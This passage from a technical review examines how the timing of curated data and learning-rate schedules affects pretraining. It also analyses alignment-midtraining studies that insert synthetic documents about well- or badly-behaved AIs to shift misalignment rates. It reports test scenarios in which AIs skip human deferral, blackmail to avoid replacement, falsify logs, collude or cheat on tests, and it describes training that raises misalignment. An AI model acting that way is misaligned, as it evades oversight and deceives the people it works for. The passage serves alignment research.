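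These results don't fit the explanation neatly. If the falling learning rate had been wasting the 5 billion good tokens, a constant rate should have helped by itself, but nearly all the gain came when the team also sorted the lower-quality text. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting puts the worst documents early, where the model can forget them. That may be right, but it would show a benefit of placing bad data early and provide little evidence about the best place for good data.

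The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data and close to zero for randomly ordered data. In the two-part set-up, combining the milder decay with averaging beat the conventional recipe by 1.64 or 1.68 points (the paper gives both figures).

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) later used the method in a much longer run, training a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens with consumer graphics cards. For the last 960 billion tokens, they ordered the documents within each source from lower-rated to higher-rated. The learning rate fell for most of this phase and then stayed constant, and they averaged six checkpoints from the constant stretch.

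To express the benefit in money, the Puro-2B team fitted a curve of benchmark score against cost for runs on randomly ordered data with a normal decay. On this curve, matching the ordered-data model would take 1.65 times its cost if it was trained with a normal decay, and 2.40 times if it was trained with the constant finish and averaging. In the second case, the ordinary recipe would need about $16,500 to match a model that cost $6,900. This estimate extends the curve well beyond the data, since the team's full-length runs cost about $6,900. The advantage over the ordinary recipe remained after identical supervised fine-tuning, with higher GSM8K scores in repeated runs. Ordering also helped considerably with a normal decay, unlike in the smaller warmup-stable-decay experiment, though Puro-2B also used a different optimizer for most of its weights.

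### Choosing the entry point and the decay together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* studies the fixed-budget question most thoroughly, with more than 250 runs. The team first trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. They then trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 2.1, 5.2 or 10 billion came from FineMath and the rest from the web. They judged each run mainly by its final loss on held-out FineMath text.

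In most of these runs, the model trained only on web text at first, then on a mixture with a constant share of maths until the end. The total amount of maths was fixed at 2.1 billion tokens, so a smaller share meant an earlier start. Maths could make up all of the text in the last tenth of the run, 20% over the last half, or 10% throughout.

When the learning rate fell linearly over the whole 21 billion tokens, saving the maths for last was the worst of these choices:

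| Placement of 2.1 billion maths tokens | Average learning rate for the maths | Final maths loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure maths in the last tenth | 7% of peak | 1.679 |
| 20% maths over the last half | 27% of peak | 1.611 |
| 10% maths throughout | 51% of peak | 1.620 |

The middle column follows from the schedule, in which the learning rate ended at a fiftieth of its peak. Starting the maths earlier meant the model trained on it at about four times the learning rate, and the loss fell. Spreading the maths over the whole run nearly doubled the rate again but did slightly worse, so the learning rate is not the only thing that matters.

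At a constant rate, the order reversed. Pure maths at the end gave a loss of 1.542, lower than any of the tested mixtures of maths and web text. The reversal also appeared with the two larger maths budgets and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its 3 billion parameters.

This helps explain a puzzling result on replay. According to the joint-scheduling team, *Replaying Pre-training Data Improves Fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that mixing old pretraining data into a later stage lowered the loss on the new data, with the same total compute. If the new data is a fixed amount of maths and the learning rate is falling, adding web text makes the maths start earlier, when the model can learn more from it. Kotha and Liang also noticed that a cosine decay could make spreading the target data evenly better than placing it last. The newer experiments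 isolate the cause by changing only the learning rate.

The team then fixed the placement of the maths and varied when the learning rate began to fall, in 19 sweeps across both models. Two of the sweeps used Python code instead of maths. In every sweep, the best schedule kept the rate at its peak when the curated data entered and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the curated stage. The table shows the 630-million-parameter model's maths loss for each maths budget. All the maths comes last except in the second column of losses, which shows the best mixture for a rate that falls throughout.

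| Maths tokens | Constant rate | Falls throughout, best mixture | Falls from the start of the maths | Falls over the last 40% of the maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion | 1.542 | 1.611 | 1.539 | 1.516 |
| 5.2 billion | 1.472 | 1.502 | 1.448 | 1.428 |
| 10 billion | 1.422 | 1.419 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

The very end was the best place for the maths data, provided the learning rate was still high when training reached it. Mixing the data in earlier made up for only part of the damage from a badly timed learning rate decay. With 2.1 billion tokens, early mixing lowered the loss by 0.068, while keeping the maths last and delaying the decay lowered it by 0.163.

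With 2.1 billion tokens of maths, the best decay was also very short, at 400 steps, or about 0.4% of all the steps since the start of pretraining. The team tested only a few lengths, so the true best could be somewhat shorter or longer. They also chose it by maths loss alone, and a developer who cares about general ability might want a longer decay. At a constant learning rate, moving the maths later usually lowered the loss on maths but raised it on web text. When the rate fell throughout, mixing the maths in earlier lowered both losses.

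Results for the mixture-of-experts model differed in some details. A decay about half as long worked best, and lowering the learning rate from the moment the maths entered was worse than not lowering it at all. A sudden switch to maths also disrupted how the model distributed tokens among its experts. In the shortest runs, raising the share of maths gradually gave a slightly lower loss than switching at once (1.600 compared with 1.608).

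### Why a constant rate favours the end

To explain the reversal, the team analysed a simplified model with a bowl-shaped loss. Some of its features matter for both web text and maths, some only for web text and some only for maths. For one maths-only feature, the expected loss at the end of training is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\theta_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda R(0)}+h\nu\int_0^T\eta(s)^2e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds\right],\qquad R(s)=\int_s^T\eta(t)\gamma(t)\,dt$$

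Here $\theta_0$ is the initial error in the feature, $\lambda$ is its importance to the loss, $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $h$ is the time between steps. The learning rate at time $t$ is $\eta(t)$, and $\gamma(t)$ is the share of maths in the batch. So $R(s)$ is the total learning rate applied to the maths data after time $s$.

The first term in the brackets is what the model has yet to learn. At a constant rate, it depends only on the total amount of maths, not on where the maths is placed. The second term is noise that has built up in the feature, including during training on web text, and only later maths can remove it. Saving all the maths for the end minimises this term because as much maths as possible then comes after each bit of noise.

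When the learning rate falls during training, the model learns more from maths that comes earlier, because the rate is higher then. In the simplified model, if the rate drops by more than about 37% of its peak and the maths budget is small enough, moving some of the maths earlier lowers the final loss. With further assumptions, the best plan for a long run is to start with web text alone, then mix in a growing share of maths, and finish on pure maths.

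Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, reach a related result by a different route. They keep the learning rate constant and vary the batch size. In their model, high-quality data teaches the same thing as other data, only with less noise. The expected gap to the best possible loss after training time $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$t^{-s}+\eta\int_0^tK(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

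The first term shrinks as the model learns, at a rate set by the problem's difficulty $s$. The second term adds up the noise, where $\sigma^2$ is the noisiness of the data at each moment and $b$ is the batch size. $K$ gives recent noise the most weight because later training has not yet reduced its effect. With a constant batch size, the cleanest data should therefore come last.

Once the batch size can vary, this advice holds only for harder problems, where training mainly needs more updates. On easier problems, where noise is the main obstacle, the developer can get more updates from the cleaner data by using smaller batches for it, and its position then doesn't affect the final loss. This theoretical model leaves out anything that only the curated text can teach, so it describes well-edited web pages better than a new subject.

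Zhu and colleagues turned this into a recipe for mid-training that cuts the batch size when the good data arrives, holds it low, then raises it at the end. A smaller batch has the same effect on the AdamW timescale as a higher learning rate. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 108 billion tokens, the recipe scored 1.70 points higher on average than warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 higher than cosine decay. With public maths and code data, it beat the strongest alternative by 3.27 points in a 600-million-parameter model and 5.25 in a mixture-of-experts model. These comparisons support learning intensively from curated data when it arrives, but they don't test late placement, because the recipe and the alternatives differ in their update schedules.

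### How much the late position adds

The runs with a constant learning rate in the joint-scheduling experiments come close to a direct test of the position effect. The runs being compared also used the same amounts of maths and web text, so neither a falling rate nor better data can explain the differences. With 10 billion tokens of maths, the final loss was 1.467 when the maths was spread over the last 80% of the run and 1.422 when it filled the last 48%.

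Later placement helped slightly. The maths loss was 2.147 before this stage, and it fell by 0.680 with the earlier placement and 0.726 with the later one, about 7% more for the same tokens. This gain is far smaller than the hundredfold ratios that come from comparing an annealing phase with the rest of pretraining.

The learning rate made a larger difference. When the same 2.1 billion tokens of maths filled the last tenth of the run, the maths loss fell by 0.47 if the rate had been declining throughout and by 0.63, about a third more, if it declined only near the end. Late tokens can count for somewhat more than earlier ones, but only if the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from them. Anyone who claims that annealing-phase tokens are especially powerful needs to specify how far the rate had fallen when the model read them.

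Even the 7% could be due to the maths coming later, to its being less diluted with web text, or both. All of these schedules continued the maths until the last step, so they can't show how much of the benefit a model would lose if a block of maths came early and a long stretch of web text followed.

Most models are also trained further after pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their pretraining had no learning rate decay, so the schedule that gives the best base model may not give the best assistant. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix curated data into the last part of pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. On reasoning puzzles, a 124-million-parameter model trained this way reached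 higher accuracy than one trained in separate stages with the same total compute. However, the team also varied how many times the model trained on the curated text, so the best results don't isolate the effect of timing.

All of these experiments measure loss or benchmark scores. The joint-scheduling study measures only loss and leaves benchmarks to future work. None of them measures a disposition, so it remains open whether a misalignment rate depends on the learning rate the way maths loss does.

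## Alignment documents inserted late: the effect on the base model and its cost

Early and late placement are harder to compare for a disposition than for maths loss, because even a small number of documents may produce nearly all the possible change. A misalignment rate can't fall below zero, and a few hundred documents about the same dilemma may teach a model as much as a few thousand. This makes it harder to interpret the results of Tice and colleagues, who inserted alignment documents at different stages of training in 6.9-billion-parameter models.

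The 500 billion tokens of pretraining text came from the DCLM web corpus. The 50-billion-token mid-training mix consisted of 25 billion tokens of long DCLM documents, 24 billion from ClimbMix and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. The questions taught the base models the format of the later test.

### Making the scenarios and the documents

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test scenarios as two-choice questions. The team gave it 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk, plus *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and asked for questions about the dangers each text describes. This produced 2,671 "article" questions. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from ten chapters of an AI safety textbook. The team made no training documents for these held-out questions.

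The instructions required misaligned options that would look useful to the AI without being cartoonishly evil. In one scenario, an AI managing critical infrastructure is unsure enough about a decision that its rules require it to defer to a human, which would take two hours. The aligned choice is to wait, and the misaligned choice is to go ahead because the decision is probably right.

A base model reads a line telling it that it is an AI, then the scenario and both options, and answers with a letter. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team used four wordings, each with the options in both orders, and averaged the eight results. To check that the options were labelled correctly, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of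 the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore contains few real dilemmas, since the right answers are obvious to a capable model.

Several language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the training documents. The prompt contained a scenario, the action the AI took and the action it rejected, along with instructions to write a text in a particular form, such as a news article, a research paper or a film plot. The text had to explain how the AI's preferences led to its decision without quoting the answer options. On average, each article question received about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The 15 million documents contain around 11 billion tokens, or about 740 each.

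### Documents throughout training

In their first comparison, Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of alignment documents to pretraining and 500 million to mid-training, about 1% of the text in each stage. The misalignment rate fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions.

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The team used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI and of menacing machines, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and trained another model on the rest. That model's misalignment rates were 31% and 22%.

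The drop on the held-out questions makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised the right action for each scenario. It is weaker evidence of a broad change in disposition, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and they cover many of the same dangers.

The team also tested two mid-training mixes containing stories about well-behaved AIs. One included 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to give the characters a steadfast AI companion. The other included 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special marker. The scenario-based documents substantially outperformed both, although the first story mix was larger. The team suggests this may be mainly because the scenario-based documents resemble the test questions. But many of the tokens in stories also go to plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect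 of similarity.

On personality questionnaires, the model trained with alignment documents scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly differed on the five standard traits, such as extraversion and openness. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. It is also uncertain whether the effect extends to realistic tasks, because a later study cited in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found no clear improvement on more realistic chat and tool-using tests.

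### The same documents at three stages

The team used the same 500 million tokens of alignment documents for both late versions in its comparison of training stages. It trained the mid-training version from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint. It trained the continued-pretraining version from the finished baseline, mixing the documents with an equal amount of text replayed from mid-training. If the team drew evenly from the full set of documents, the 500 million tokens would still include about 250 documents for each article question.

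The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models. The last two columns give the fall in the rate per billion alignment tokens.

| Where the documents came | Alignment tokens | Article questions | Held-out questions | Points per billion, article | Points per billion, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 0 | 44.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% | 6.5 | 6.1 |
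| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 4.3% | 77 | 71 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% | 88 | 78 |

Per token, the late documents appear to be 12 to 14 times as effective as documents spread throughout the run.

Of the two late versions, only the mid-training one resembles an annealing phase. During pretraining, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve from 0.0003 to 0.000012. At the start of mid-training, the team raised it to 0.000225, nearly 19 times its last value, then lowered it to zero along another cosine curve. For continued pretraining, they raised it again, from zero to 0.000225, and brought it back to zero within about 240 steps.

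Assuming the documents were evenly mixed into each stage, the model trained on them at about half the peak learning rate on average in both late versions. Few of them fell in the last steps, where the learning rate was close to zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether a misalignment rate depends on the learning rate the way maths loss does.

### Dose or position

Most of the twelvefold difference comes from the sizes of the doses. For the article questions, the ratio between mid-training and insertion throughout is

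$$\frac{38.7/0.5}{35.5/5.5}=\frac{38.7}{35.5}\times\frac{5.5}{0.5}=1.09\times11\approx12$$

The mid-training version lowered the misalignment rate by 9% more than the version with documents throughout. The remaining factor of 11 arises because the second version received 11 times as many documents. Even if that version had reached a misalignment rate of 0%, its reduction would have been 8.1 points per billion tokens, less than a ninth of the mid-training figure.

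As in the invented maths run, these numbers could appear even if position made no difference, as long as the effect levelled off quickly. This would happen if the first 500 million tokens lowered the rate to between 5% and 10% wherever they came in training.

Scores during mid-training suggest that the effect saturates quickly. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps, or about 8.4 billion tokens, and found that the rates typically reached their final level relatively early in the stage. At 1% of the mix, 2,000 steps contain only about 84 million tokens of synthetic documents, so far fewer than 500 million tokens might have been enough. The documents near the end of mid-training, when learning rates were lowest, apparently changed the rate very little.

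Other versions complicate this explanation. The team repeated the comparison with the documents in which AIs behave badly, and again with alignment documents on the filtered corpus. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions:

| Documents and corpus | None | Throughout | Mid-training | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
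| Alignment, filtered corpus | 30.9% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Misalignment, ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 73.5% |

The misalignment documents are a useful check because they raise the misalignment rate, which has plenty of room to rise. Using 500 million tokens of them in mid-training alone raised the rate by 22.5 points. When the model had already trained on another 5 billion tokens of them, the total increase was only 6.1 points. Diminishing returns could make the earlier documents useless, but couldn't make the model less misaligned with them than without them.

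The order of training seems to matter. The model trained with misalignment documents throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, even though the share of these documents in the mix hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues call this unexpected and found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain it. The higher learning rate and new text in mid-training may have undone part of the earlier effect, while the misalignment documents had become too familiar to restore it. If so, early documents do lose influence, and later ones can also have less effect when a model has already seen many like them.

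The optimizer gives only a modest mechanical reason to favour the late documents. *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the baseline's checkpoint, lists a weight decay of 0.1. With that value and the published learning rates and batch size, and assuming weight decay works as in AdamW, the averaging weights of the two stages are roughly

$$\text{pretraining: }(1-e^{-1.86})\,e^{-0.134}\approx74\%\qquad\text{mid-training: }1-e^{-0.134}\approx12.5\%$$

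The rest of the average comes from the starting weights. Pretraining has ten times as many tokens, so a mid-training token counts about 1.7 times as much in the average as a pretraining token. Drift in the weights would increase the advantage of later text, so the true ratio could be higher. But the formula alone is no reason to expect a factor of 12.

### Mid-training compared with continued pretraining

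The two late versions offer a fairer comparison of positions because they use the same 500 million tokens of documents, the same peak learning rate, and almost the same averaging weight for each token. On the ordinary corpus, the later position had the larger effect. Alignment documents lowered the rate by 43.8 points at the later position, compared with 38.7 at the earlier one, and misalignment documents raised it by 28.8 points, compared with 22.5.

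On the filtered corpus, however, continued pretraining did slightly worse than mid-training, with a rate of 2.8% compared with 2.3%. It also did worse on the held-out questions, at 1.5% compared with 0.8%. These differences are small, but they don't fit a simple rule that later insertion is better.

The two late versions also differed in how concentrated the alignment documents were. In mid-training, they made up 1% of each batch, or around 57 documents among 4.2 million tokens. In continued pretraining, they made up half of each batch, or around 2,850 documents. AdamW largely removes the scale of the gradient, so documents that make up half the batch can move the weights much more directly than documents mixed with 99 times as much ordinary text. Diluting the documents to 1% of a longer continued-pretraining run would test this.

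Continued pretraining also added half a billion tokens of replay and a second rise in the learning rate. The team could have estimated the effect of these additions by training the baseline on a billion tokens of only replay, but the published results include no such run. Extra training alone is an implausible explanation for the change, because misalignment documents produced the opposite results.

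Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once. Their standard errors of one or two percentage points measure variation across the eight forms of the prompt, not variation between training runs. They cite research that found training to be fairly stable across random seeds, but couldn't afford to check this for their own models. Differences of 30 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 9.2% and 6.0% could easily be, especially since the model with documents throughout came from a separate pretraining run with the data in a different order.

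### The missing run

A direct test of position would put 500 million tokens of alignment documents early in pretraining, for example as 1% of the first 50 billion tokens, and none later. The model would then go through the same mid-training as the baseline.

If this model's misalignment rate ended near 6%, the late position would have added almost nothing, and the large per-token effect would come from the small dose. A rate near 45% would mean that the documents had to come late to have any lasting effect on the base model. A rate in between would give the first reasonable estimate of how much position affects this disposition. The learning rate was higher early in pretraining than in mid-training, so a complete design would also vary its schedule.

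A new run from scratch would cost about $35,000 at the prices the team assumes, but a partial test could be cheaper. *Deep Ignorance* provides intermediate checkpoints for most of its models, so if a suitable one exists, researchers could insert the documents after 400 billion tokens and repeat only the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining and the mid-training stage. By proportion, this would take around 5,500 H100-hours, a little over a quarter of a full run. This test would not cover the earliest part of training, but it could show whether the effect lasts through 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and the rise in the learning rate.

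Tests of smaller doses would take even less compute. Continued-pretraining runs with 10, 50 and 100 million tokens of documents would show how quickly the effect saturates when the documents are added at the end of training. But without the early runs, they couldn't show whether it saturates more slowly when the documents are added at the start.

### Other experiments on timing

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. This data included refusal examples and harmful web pages rewritten with warnings. Before it was added, the models trained only on text judged safe. A fourth model trained only on such text throughout.

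With ordinary sampling, the base models completed harmful requests least often when the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and most often when it was never included. With a decoding method that used warning markers from the safety data to discard risky continuations, including the data from the start of training worked best.

These results also suggest that more safety data isn't always better, but they don't separate the effect of when the data is introduced from the effect of how much is used. Once introduced, the data stayed in the mix until the end, so it was present for 240 billion tokens of training when introduced 60% of the way through, and for all 600 billion when introduced at the start. Because all three models were trained on the data late in the run, the results also don't show the effect of using it only early.

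*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about a desired AI persona in mid-training lowered a misalignment score from 67.1% to 56.9% in a model that had seen such documents since the start of pretraining, but had little effect without that early exposure. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Tice and colleagues, in which models without early exposure changed the most. The studies used different documents and tests, and the closer match between documents and questions in Tice and colleagues' study may account for some of the difference. Adding a small number of documents about good behaviour late in training doesn't reliably produce a drop of nearly 40 points.

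Synthetic documents added late can also fail to change what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduce errors into papers on dangerous biology, then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data of models with the same architecture. They hoped the false information would suppress the real knowledge more strongly than filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit, and the models often scored higher on the biology questions after training on the false papers. The team suspects that the papers helped the models guess answers from superficial clues, and that documents written independently of one another didn't teach a coherent false belief.

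The alignment documents' effect was easier to produce because they repeated a consistent pattern, in which an AI considers a harmful action and chooses a safe one, and only had to change which kind of AI the model predicts. A small amount may therefore have been enough at any stage of training.

### The cost of adding documents

Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens adds about 0.18% to the 550 billion tokens of base-model training. A full run takes 20,000 H100-hours, so the extra stage would take about 36, or roughly nine minutes on the 256-chip cluster that Tice and colleagues used. This estimate is slightly too high because the 20,000 hours include post-training. *Deep Ignorance* reports 15,632 hours for 550 billion tokens of base-model training, which would put the extra stage at about 28 H100-hours.

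The team assumes a price of $1.75 per chip-hour and spent about $500 per billion tokens of synthetic text. The other figures below are proportional to these.

| Item | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full training run | 20,000 | $35,000 |
| Repeating mid-training with alignment documents | 1,800 | $3,200 |
| Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens | 36 | $64 |
| Writing 500 million tokens of documents | – | $250 |
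| Writing 5.5 billion tokens of documents | – | $2,750 |

At this scale, writing the documents for continued pretraining costs about four times as much as training on them, and the two together cost less than 1% of the full run. Adding the documents during mid-training costs far more if a team has to repeat that stage, but if the team is about to run it anyway, an extra 500 million tokens takes only about 18 more hours.

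These estimates leave out the work of choosing which behaviours to teach, writing and checking the scenarios, and trying versions that fail. They also apply only if the team has a base model to start from. A team that starts from a finished assistant would probably have to repeat the post-training. Supervised fine-tuning alone would take roughly 145 hours by the same proportion, four times as long as the continued pretraining.

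If the same number of documents were enough for a large model, they would make up an even smaller share of its training data. For Llama 3 405B, 1 billion tokens would be about 0.006% of the 15.6 trillion used in pretraining. But Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of documents can shift a larger model, so applying the 0.006% figure to current systems would be risky.

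The documents may also make a model less capable. After fine-tuning and preference optimisation, the team tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and following instructions. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Documents and corpus | None | Throughout | Mid-training | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, ordinary corpus | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| Alignment, filtered corpus | 48 | 47 | 48 | 48 |
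| Misalignment, ordinary corpus | 49 | 46 | 48 | 49 |

On the ordinary corpus, adding alignment documents late lowered benchmark scores by about 2 points overall, and including them throughout training lowered scores by about 4. Including them throughout lowered the ARC-Easy and PIQA scores by 11 points each but didn't change the instruction-following score. With late documents, MMLU fell from 53 to 47 in both versions, while GSM8K rose by a point or two.

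It is unclear how much of this loss the alignment documents caused. MMLU fell by 6 points in both late versions on the ordinary corpus, which makes a chance result less likely. But the same documents lowered MMLU by only 1 point on the filtered corpus, and late misalignment documents lowered it by at most 1 point on the ordinary corpus. If training on such text generally damaged a model's knowledge, both of these cases should have shown a similar loss.

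Even a little harmless training can change MMLU scores by a few points. In a side experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, training on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions from MMLU's own training set lowered two models' MMLU scores by 2.1 and 3.2 points, but raised their scores on another language benchmark by 8 to 10 points. A 2-point drop in the average after one run is therefore weak evidence that the alignment documents reduced capabilities. Repeated runs with neutral documents in their place would give a better estimate. A control for the version with alignment documents throughout training would also need that version's new data order, which Tice and colleagues suggest may explain part of its larger loss.

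## How much of the effect remains after post-training

People normally use a post-trained assistant, so a low misalignment rate in the base model is worth little if post-training raises it again.

### Tice and colleagues' models after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every version of their model the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3's but without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning took two passes over 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens. Preference optimisation followed, on about 260,000 pairs of answers. Both stages included safety examples, mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests.

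They then repeated the two-choice test under several system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). With a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the model with alignment documents throughout training chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. The table gives the percentages for that prompt and two others.

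| Where the documents came | Base model | Post-trained, instructions only | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Throughout training | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Mid-training only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

All three versions with alignment documents still do much better than the baseline, but the two late versions no longer do best. The version with documents throughout now has the lowest rate under every prompt, continued pretraining is close behind, and mid-training is clearly third. The order is the same on the held-out questions.

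Tice and colleagues say that adding the documents in mid-training alone gives most of the benefit of including them throughout. The mid-training version achieved 81% of the reduction seen in the version with documents throughout under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, 73% under the "AI assistant" prompt, and 49% with instructions only.

The baseline's rate on the article questions is 6 points higher when the prompt includes a statement that the model is an AI assistant than when it contains only instructions for answering. None of the three versions with alignment documents shows such a rise. This fits Tice and colleagues' view that training on ordinary web text leads a model to predict bad behaviour from AIs, and that the documents change this prediction.

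Comparing a version's lead over its baseline before and after post-training gives an estimate of how much of the effect survived. The "AI assistant" prompt is the closest match to the base-model test, in which the model was also told that it was an AI. The leads below are in percentage points on the article questions. The filtered versions have their own baseline, a model trained on the filtered corpus without alignment documents.

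| Corpus and placement | Lead before post-training | Lead after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, throughout | 35.5 | 28.6 | 81% |
| Ordinary, mid-training | 38.7 | 20.8 | 54% |
| Ordinary, continued pretraining | 43.8 | 26.6 | 61% |
| Filtered, throughout | 26.7 | 20.8 | 78% |
| Filtered, mid-training | 28.6 | 13.9 | 49% |
| Filtered, continued pretraining | 28.1 | 16.9 | 60% |

The shares of the effect that remain are very similar on the two corpora. They change with the system prompt, but the mid-training version keeps the smallest share under every prompt. It is also the only version that received all its alignment documents during an annealing phase. Continued pretraining came after that phase, with its own short rise and fall in the learning rate.

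Post-training brought the versions closer together. Under the "AI assistant" prompt, it lowered the baseline's rate by about 4 points and raised the continued-pretraining version's rate from 0.9% to 14.4%. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents are about AIs that might deceive people or seize power, while the safety examples in post-training are mostly about users asking for something harmful.

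The optimizer can't explain much of this loss. Supervised fine-tuning took about 3,800 steps, with an average learning rate of about 0.00004. If weight decay was 0.1, as in pretraining, the share of their averaging weight that earlier updates kept was

$$e^{-0.00004\times0.1\times3{,}800}\approx98.5\%$$

Almost all of the documents' contribution to the average therefore remained. The rates must have changed mainly because of what the new conversations taught the model. This also helps resolve the conflict between the fourth premise and the first two. Fine-tuning came last and used eight times as many tokens as the late documents, yet about half or more of the documents' effect remained under the matching prompt. Later training may leave a disposition mostly unchanged if the training has little to do with it.

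Documents about badly behaved AIs had less predictable effects. When the team added them late, post-training removed most of the increase in misalignment, leaving a difference of about 6 points from the baseline under the "AI assistant" prompt. When the documents were present throughout training, the post-trained model showed less misalignment than the baseline (26.8% compared with 41.0%). Tice and colleagues point to work by Kenneth Li and others (2025), which suggests that early exposure to undesirable text can make a model easier to steer away from it later.

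Post-training mostly removed the other effects of the alignment documents, such as the differences between the base models on questionnaires about Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether further, harmless fine-tuning would bring back the base-model misalignment rates. Ji and colleagues (2025) had argued that language models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, which they call alignment elasticity. Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on 728 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python conversations, and the misalignment rates stayed close to where post-training had left them. This is a mild test, because the extra stage was less than a fifth as long as the original fine-tuning and reused questions from mid-training.

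A comparison with other models makes the large gap harder to interpret. Under the "AI assistant" prompt, the 7B Olmo 3 model chose the misaligned option 13.6% of the time and the 7B OLMo 2 model 13.0%. The best of Tice and colleagues' versions did so 12.4% of the time with the ordinary corpus and 10.6% with the filtered one. Ai2 trained the Olmo models on several times as much text and gave them fuller post-training. Stronger ordinary training may therefore produce most of the same improvement on this test, leaving less for alignment documents to add.

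### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents under conditions closer to those of commercial models. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues took a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, after its standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 of the misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage.

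All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the documents' effect. The three models ended with similar scores on science and programming tests.

OpenAI trained the model on the documents after pretraining, with no other text mixed in, though it calls this stage midtraining. The design is closest to Tice and colleagues' continued-pretraining version, but without the replay. The post doesn't give the learning-rate schedule, so the experiment can't show what effect the documents would have during pretraining, while the learning rate decays.

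As expected, the model trained on alignment documents did best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on misalignment documents did worst, and the model trained on neither came between them. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had, so they had less room to differ.

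The difference between the models trained on alignment and misalignment documents largely disappeared in conversation. OpenAI used seven chat tests, including compliance with its published rules for model behaviour and a search for deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic. The two models scored similarly on five. The one trained on alignment documents did better on a scenario in which the AI could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the other did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions affecting people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the model trained without either set of documents, and substantially better on those two.

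In agentic tests, where a model uses tools on its own, the average scores of the three models did not differ significantly. Some tests came from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on alignment documents did best on tests of falsified logs and collusion between AIs, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

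The collusion result might reflect the documents' content, since some of them describe an AI monitor deciding whether to report a flaw in another AI's code. If so, documents covering more kinds of agentic work might help more widely. But a couple of favourable results could also be chance, given several tests and one run of each model.

In OpenAI's results, the documents' effect persisted through reinforcement learning when measured with multiple-choice questions that closely resemble the documents, but it did not carry over reliably to other situations. A developer who tested only with those questions would see a lasting benefit and might wrongly expect the same in a deployed agent.

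#### The salience explanation

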